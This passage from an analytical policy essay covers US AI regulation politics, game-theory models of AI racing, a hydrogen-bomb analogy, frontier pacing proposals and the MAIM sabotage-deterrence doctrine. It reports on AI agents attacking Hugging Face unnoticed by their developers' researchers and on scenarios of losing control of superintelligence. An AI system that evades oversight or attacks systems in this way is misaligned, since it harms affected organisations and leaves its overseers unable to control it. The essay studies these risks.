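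The same argument counts against stopping the states from making their own rules. At a Washington event in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised the three-year block on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A law that expires after a year or two would be one answer to the problem of speed. Basumallik and colleagues suggest this for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, since it would force Congress to review them.

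Another objection is that large companies benefit from complicated rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies", according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. He is probably right, but this supports one federal law rather than none. The objection is also weaker against a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's, because a start-up cannot afford a training run large enough to be covered. The largest companies could still capture the rules later if they helped write audit standards that suited their own methods.

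The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

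The strongest objection for most people in the Pentagon is the race with China. On the day Sanders introduced his bill, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. This is a serious objection to the bill. Sanders has asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a joint pause, but his bill's pause would bind American companies whether or not China stopped too. The objection is much weaker against audits or incident reports, which need not delay a training run.

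The administration prefers voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. Trahan objects that Congress has not authorised Trump's AI task force, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has asked whether it will produce real protections or only publicity (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Their criticism would carry more weight if Congress had passed something itself. Its most decisive vote on AI so far was probably in July 2025, when senators voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which preserved states' power to regulate AI but set no federal rules.

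### What the public wants

Americans were worried about AI before the events of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half said they were more concerned, and 10% more excited. That spring, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules.

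Neither question was about extinction. Someone could be concerned about AI in daily life because of cheating at school, and Gallup combined safety with data security, which many people care about for privacy reasons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked 2,000 adults a more relevant question in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. The institute also had an interest in the result, though wording is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

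People can easily tell a pollster that they want safety, but the polls do not show what they would give up for it or whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked.

### Did AI decide the election?

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate, and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

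The exit poll is good evidence that AI had become a major political subject, but much weaker evidence that it changed the result. If 55% of voters said the issue weighed heavily on them but split between the parties the same way as everyone else, AI would have mattered to most voters without changing the outcome in any seat. To show that AI helped Democrats, a pollster would have to find that voters had switched to them because of it.

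There were plenty of other reasons. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, and the country had been at war with Iran. The poll result also combines AI with data centres, so a voter who blamed a new data centre for a higher electricity bill would count the same as one who feared human extinction, though moving the data centre to another state might satisfy the first voter.

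A better test would compare pairs of similar districts where only one had a fight over a data centre, or pairs of similar candidates where only one campaigned on AI safety. Without such a comparison, the cautious conclusion is that worry about AI coincided with a Democratic victory and may have added to it, though there is no good evidence that fear of extinction contributed.

Politicians may act on the mandate anyway, because they respond to what they think won the election. Sixteen days after the vote, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal one. The election had strengthened her side's position, and the change removes one of the main objections raised by people who want stricter rules. Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Yassamin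 Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the same and said it "can't wait until 2027".

An AI law will probably need support from Republicans such as Hawley and Obernolte. The Democrats will not control Congress until January, and even then they will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate. They will also be far from the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by Trump, who has promised not to hinder the industry. The need for Republican votes makes audits or testing much more likely than a ban.

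Democrats also disagree about who should write it. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, while Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint committee of both chambers. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee in the House because it would take work away from them. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled one out as of October. Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony by senior Pentagon officials, who could then say whether the steering committee has met.

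The new majority's first defence bill will begin with the president's budget request in February 2027. If it takes as long as the bill for fiscal 2026, it will become law in December, after Hinton's year has ended and about two weeks before the steering committee ends.

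## When is racing rational if the winner may lose control?

When Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon called an AI slowdown "unilateral disarmament", he assumed that the country that wins the race will have a weapon it can use. But if the winner may lose control of its AI, a country has to weigh the danger of losing the race against the danger of a disaster that kills everyone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show which beliefs would make racing the better choice for a self-interested country, but not whether those beliefs are true.

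### How a rival makes the leader less careful

Much of the later work builds on a simple model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

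A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. If the follower accepts second place, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's win. The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

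s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing first place, which is s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. When D/e is less than 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − D/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The follower would get an expected payoff of 0.1 whether it waited (0.5 × 0.2) or overtook with a safety level of 0.1. If the lead were half as large, safety would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise to 75%. Halving the enmity instead would let the leader be completely safe.

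The follower never wins in this version, but its willingness to take a bigger risk is enough to make the leader reckless. The result gives some support to people who want a large American lead, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions, though a larger lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety. The result gives as much support to people who want better relations with China.

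### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
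| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make a disaster more likely, and so does more information about where each team stands. A team without that information has to choose one level of caution for every situation, while a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a team strong enough to win while being careful. If skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

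The model has serious limits, some of which its creators acknowledge. All teams feel the same enmity, and they choose their safety level once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. No team can decide not to build. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the model also affects every team equally. The most generous assumption is that any team can be completely safe if it gives up enough speed, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe at any speed. The model's percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but it is useful for showing whether each change raises or lowers the danger.

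### Should one country slow down alone?

A narrower question for an official in Washington is whether the United States should slow down when China might not. The example below uses invented numbers to show what the answer depends on.

A safe win is worth 1 to the country, a rival's safe win is worth v (the same as 1 − e above), and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the country races, it has a 90% chance of being first, and the total risk of catastrophe from either side's AI is 20%. If it slows down, its chance of being first falls to 60% and the total risk to 10%. Assuming that the risk is the same whoever comes first, the expected values are:

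- racing: 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1v)
- slowing: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v)

At v = 0.5, racing scores 0.76 and slowing down scores 0.72, so the country should race. At v = 0.8, racing scores 0.784 and slowing down scores 0.828, so it should slow down. The two scores are equal when v is about 0.64.

A v of 0.5 is more extreme than it sounds, because it means the country values a safe Chinese victory the same as a coin toss between its own victory and everyone's death. Even at 0.8, the country would accept a one-in-five chance of everyone's death to win rather than let China win safely.

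The choice also depends on how much of the risk the country can remove by itself. If racing still carries a 20% risk, the value of v needed to justify slowing down changes like this:

| Total risk if the country slows down | Slowing is better if v is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 15% | 0.81 |
| 18% | 0.92 |
| 20% | Never |

Racing can be the better choice even when the danger is greater. Suppose the risk is about three times as great as in the earlier example, at 60% if the country races and 58% if it slows down. At v = 0.8, racing scores 0.392 and slowing down scores 0.386. Racing is slightly better because slowing down reduces the risk by only two percentage points.

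*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy AGI early however large the possible catastrophe is, basically because it would hit everyone, whoever caused it. If a country expects its rival to run the same risk anyway, the size of the disaster counts equally against racing and against holding back, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Jay Clayton's objection to a pause, that other countries would keep developing the technology, is strongest in this situation. The United States is probably not in it, because American companies develop many of the most advanced models and their work is probably a large part of the total risk. But a slowdown would have to make the eventual system safer, since reaching the same danger two years later would remove very little of it.

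### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Both countries might do better if both slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma they won't, because each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, and races only if it expects the other to race.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the risk of disaster above which the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival has stopped does better to stop too. If the country builds superintelligence alone, it might win or it might cause a disaster. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the two balance at a 10% risk (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9), and at any higher risk the country should stop. The break-even risk is 1% if the disaster would be 99 times as bad as winning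 would be good, and 50% if it would be only as bad as winning would be good.

This threshold doesn't depend on how much the country would hate to lose, because a rival that has stopped can't win. Fear of losing matters only when the country isn't sure its rival has stopped. One commenter on the essay objected that winning might be worth far more to an individual leader, who could hope that superintelligence would cure ageing and save him from dying.

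*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In its example, the outcome is worth 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 2 to that country and 0 to the other. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. The paper concludes that countries could cooperate even if their ways of checking on each other were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because the example values joint restraint so highly. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

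RAND's researchers are less optimistic. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they see in going faster. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The single-round version of the game assumes that AGI will arrive, so countries choose only how carefully to develop it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, suggests that accounting for dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's researchers therefore disagree with Katzke and Futerman less about the logic than about how bad a race would be.

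Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give formulas for the point at which a pause becomes rational. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Take two countries that are level, would get nothing from a rival's win, and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The formulas then give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Result |
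|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise race |
| Above about 8.9 times | Each pauses even if the other races |

These boundaries correspond to a v of about 0.61 and 0.90 on the scale of the one-country example. If one country is ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

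Roussel and colleagues say they depart from the Armstrong model by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. That is mostly a change of scale, since making the catastrophe worse has the same effect as lowering enmity in the older model. Their assumption that a pause removes all the risk matters more, and it makes pausing look better than it probably is. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which would welcome a result that favors pausing, though anyone can check the algebra.

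Real countries can also watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only holding back is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, and the firms might race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

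Knowing about a rival's AI helps firms sustain pacing in this model. If a firm can hide its best AI until release, it can cheat and build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found a different effect because teams in their model could not respond to each other, so learning about a rival could only tempt a team to cut corners.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less reassuring about trust. It shows that both firms may keep going until disaster is certain if they are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be irrational. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm may wait for the other to stop first, but very fast detection solves this problem.

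The paper also quotes the heads of two AI companies who seem to see their situation as a trust dilemma. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

Most of these models assume that both sides agree about the danger. Trump has called the extinction warnings a hoax. If he means it, he would put the risk of catastrophe near zero and race almost regardless of his v. A Chinese leader who did fear losing control could then hold back only by accepting second place.

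### Why one warning supports opposite policies

So far the danger of AI and the value of winning have been separate numbers, but a warning of extinction can change estimates of both. If an AI system could defeat every army on earth and kill everyone, its owners could also use it to defeat an enemy, as long as they kept control of it.

Suppose an official starts with a v of 0.8 and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% if America races and 2.5% if it slows down. With the earlier chances of being first, racing scores 0.931 and slowing down 0.897, so he wants to race. Then the researcher's warning persuades him that the risks are 20% and 10%. If nothing else changes, he now prefers to slow down, by 0.828 to 0.784. But the warning may also persuade him that whoever controls superintelligence will dominate everyone else. If his v falls to 0.5 as a result, racing scores higher again, by 0.76 to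 0.72, and he rejects the slowdown the researcher wanted even though he believes the warning about the danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He argued that it would be intolerable for an authoritarian rival to have it first, so a coalition of democracies led by the United States should get there sooner. Advocates of racing often add that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work near the end, which fits the D/e result.

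Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds only if a very capable AI also brings an advantage that arrives too suddenly for rivals to keep up, survives any theft of the model's weights, and overcomes nuclear deterrence. James Fearon doubts that nuclear deterrence can be overcome.

The promise to use the lead for safety work is also hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive a country's AI policy, which means avoiding rules that would slow its own developers. To keep the promise, a government that had defended that policy for years would have to reverse it just when its rival seemed closest.

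Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's main assumption, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because keeping Chinese spies out gives China more reason to use force, and if they get in, China keeps up and the United States gains little.

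They make a similar argument about control. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very fast, which would leave people the least time to learn to control it. The system would also, by definition, be stronger than the armies that might have to stop it. Even if its owners kept control, the few people in charge could overpower Congress and the courts as easily as they could overpower a foreign enemy. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

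This is a good reply to anyone who treats superintelligence as all-powerful if China builds it but as an ordinary engineering project if the United States does. But it doesn't show that a country will hold back. In another of the paper's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. The United States decides to build it because it considers a Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as bad as extinction.

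That decision depends entirely on treating Chinese dominance as no better than everyone's death. If China were also 90% likely to keep control, stopping would leave a 2% chance of extinction, compared with 10% for building. By building, the United States would accept five times the risk of extinction to make sure China did not win. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would still prefer joint restraint. They are probably right, but that doesn't help a president who expects China to go ahead.

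The threat of a Chinese attack is also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing, but find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think that could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's data centres, and less likely to prepare for losing control of their own AI. Convincing these leaders that superintelligence is possible could therefore lead them to take more precautions with their own AI, but also make them more likely to attack a rival.

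If Fearon is right to doubt that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the United States would have less reason to race and China would have less reason to attack. The danger of losing control would remain, because an AI system might harm people in many ways without first destroying every missile.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

American leaders faced a related choice in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, ending a four-year American monopoly. Some scientists, including Edward Teller, wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

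In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of its members said that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to promise not to develop it. They argued that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise, and already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

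On 31 January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb at a meeting that lasted a few minutes. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

Truman asked about the chance of coming second. Fermi and Rabi had also considered how bad second place would be, and thought it bearable because the United States would have some warning and could still retaliate. In the terms above, they thought v was fairly high and that the United States would lose little by waiting.

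Later evidence gives each side some support. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb three years later. Soviet scientists had begun their work before Truman decided to pursue the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still built its own bomb in time.

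Sakharov and York could both be right. American restraint probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet Union, but it probably wouldn't have put the United States at its mercy either. The Soviet Union's ability to build the bomb was therefore not enough to show that Truman had no choice. Building the bomb didn't make the United States safe either. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis turning into nuclear war was between one in three and even.

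The hydrogen bomb is a poor comparison for superintelligence on the question of control, because a bomb has no goals and does not act on its own. Oppenheimer's committee feared what governments would do with the weapon, while AI researchers fear that a system might act against its owner's wishes. Truman could race to build the bomb with little risk of losing control of it. The winner of a race to superintelligence might not have that assurance, which makes the case for restraint stronger than it was in 1950.

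Other differences favour racing. The Soviet Union could come second and still deter an attack, but a country that fell behind while AI was improving itself very rapidly might not recover. The United States could also detect a nuclear explosion from far away, whereas a company or government might use a new AI system internally for months before anyone outside knew what it could do. York's plan of waiting for the rival to test first would be much riskier with AI.

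A closer parallel is the wartime atomic bomb project, where some physicists worried that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk, which puts his v very close to 1. The physicists calculated before the test that the danger was negligible, but nobody has been able to make a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

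## Could the United States slow down without giving China the lead?

A country that slows down alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves the pace of its AI development while China continues as before. China catches up after twelve months. In that time American developers do work that would have taken six months at the old pace, so the slowdown gives them six extra months for safety research. China would take longer to catch up if the slowdown were gentler, and less time if the United States stopped completely, but the gain would still be six months.

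To get more time than that, the United States would have to slow China down as well, by agreement or by force. Otherwise it would need some way to come out ahead even after losing its lead.

### Pacing from a lead

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

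In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They are unsure how serious the danger is but think the government should prepare anyway, starting with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

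OpenAI supported the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new AI capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

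*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks companies to start slowing down now. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves, so researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

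He proposes starting with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banks already have government supervisors of this kind. Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help with antitrust law to do this.

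The plan depends on China only at that point. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Huang has an obvious interest in a faster race because he sells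 the chips it requires. The others risked little by agreeing, because the slowdown would also bind their competitors.

The main objection is that the American lead is too small. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind, and Trump has estimated about a year. If China kept its present pace, even a one-year lead would allow only the lower end of Amodei's year or two, and using it would leave America with no lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

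His best answer is that China's pace isn't fixed. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures cut China's pace by a quarter in the opening example, China would need 24 months to catch up instead of 12. China might also slow down without new controls, because some of its developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from.

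thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. The Institute for Progress wants to extend the lead for a similar reason. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

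However, these measures make an agreement harder to reach, because Amodei would be asking China to slow down with the United States while the United States tried to widen its lead. The New Indian Express objects that he gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data about incidents with Beijing. It cites the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the country behind stops trying to overtake when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. Smith (2026) likewise argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has to be "properly scared". Evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face break-in might frighten Chinese leaders more than a speech by an American executive would. But the United States could also use the chip controls in a negotiation, by offering to relax them in return for inspections.

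A limit on the pace of AI development would also be hard to enforce. A data centre training a better model looks from outside like one answering users' questions, so satellites could not check compliance the way they could count missile silos. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

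In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) suggested a simpler rule that inspectors inside a company could check. For the first 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve future models. Anthropic would try this voluntarily for 14 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how much time this would buy. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are median delays from its model, assuming that companies applied the rule to every new model:

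| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The delays are short partly because researchers could keep using the previous AI model while they waited. The same forecasting model suggests postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research would continue in the meantime. All these figures are very uncertain, but a much cruder calculation gives a similar result. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of models after recursive self-improvement begins. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay is 12 weeks. He compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while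 driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The United States could therefore go through the waiting period without losing its lead, even if that lead is small, but it would gain far less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he changed his mind about safety.

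The two sides disagree mostly about how long it will take to solve alignment, and neither has strong evidence. The United States might be able to slow down almost alone if a year is enough, but no plausible lead over China would be long enough if it takes ten.

Evaluators also may not see enough. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi reports that AI companies have not given them the full access that an employee has, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. If the Chinese government had to rely on these evaluators, it would probably want them to have more access.

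### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that fear could slow AI development in both countries without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the commission that told Congress to win the AI competition, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, since the country would be in danger whether the rival lost control of the system or kept it. A government that expected sabotage would see little point in starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear attacks, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

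A rival could respond with increasing force:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, devices and internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those buildings.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks would rarely be necessary. They also think a country could not protect its project well enough to escape the threat. Building the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in.

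Deterrence would last only if both governments understood the threat and responded to it rationally. The paper recommends that they explain to each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last idea comes from the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Governments would also have to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might ignore the threat.

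MAIM does not depend on China trusting the United States or sharing its fear of losing control of AI, because fear of American domination alone would give a Chinese leader the same reason to act. But the US government would have to accept that China could disable the best American AI projects. A president who has promised "unchallenged" dominance would find that hard to admit, let alone put into a formal understanding.

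Detection is another problem. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that deterring superintelligence has an "observability problem". A country can see large data centres from space, but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. That may be true, but OpenAI's own researchers did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a Chinese spy who read all the researchers' messages might not have known either.

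Governments would also need to know what should trigger an attack. In nuclear deterrence, the forbidden act is unmistakable. The closest equivalent in MAIM is the start of fully automated AI research, but companies such as Anthropic are approaching that gradually. If China planned to attack once AI did all of a company's research, it is unclear what it should do at 60%, or how it would know the figure. Each increase might look too small to justify the danger of responding.

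Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that would help them distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They suggest that AI systems could check whether code followed the rules without revealing trade secrets, though they call this speculative. MAIM is supposed to replace arms control, but it would look much more like arms control if the inspections worked.

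Critics of MAIM worry most about escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, in peacetime, because of what an AI system might later be able to do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. The threat is not believable if they are right, and a mistaken intelligence report could lead to an attack if they are wrong.

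Hendrycks and colleagues propose staying low on the escalation ladder by developing better cyberattacks. Their model is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran repaired the damage and continued enriching uranium, so such attacks may only cause a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that training runs often fail unpredictably, which makes an attack easy to disguise. Secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, however, because a developer who blames a failed run on bad luck will try again.

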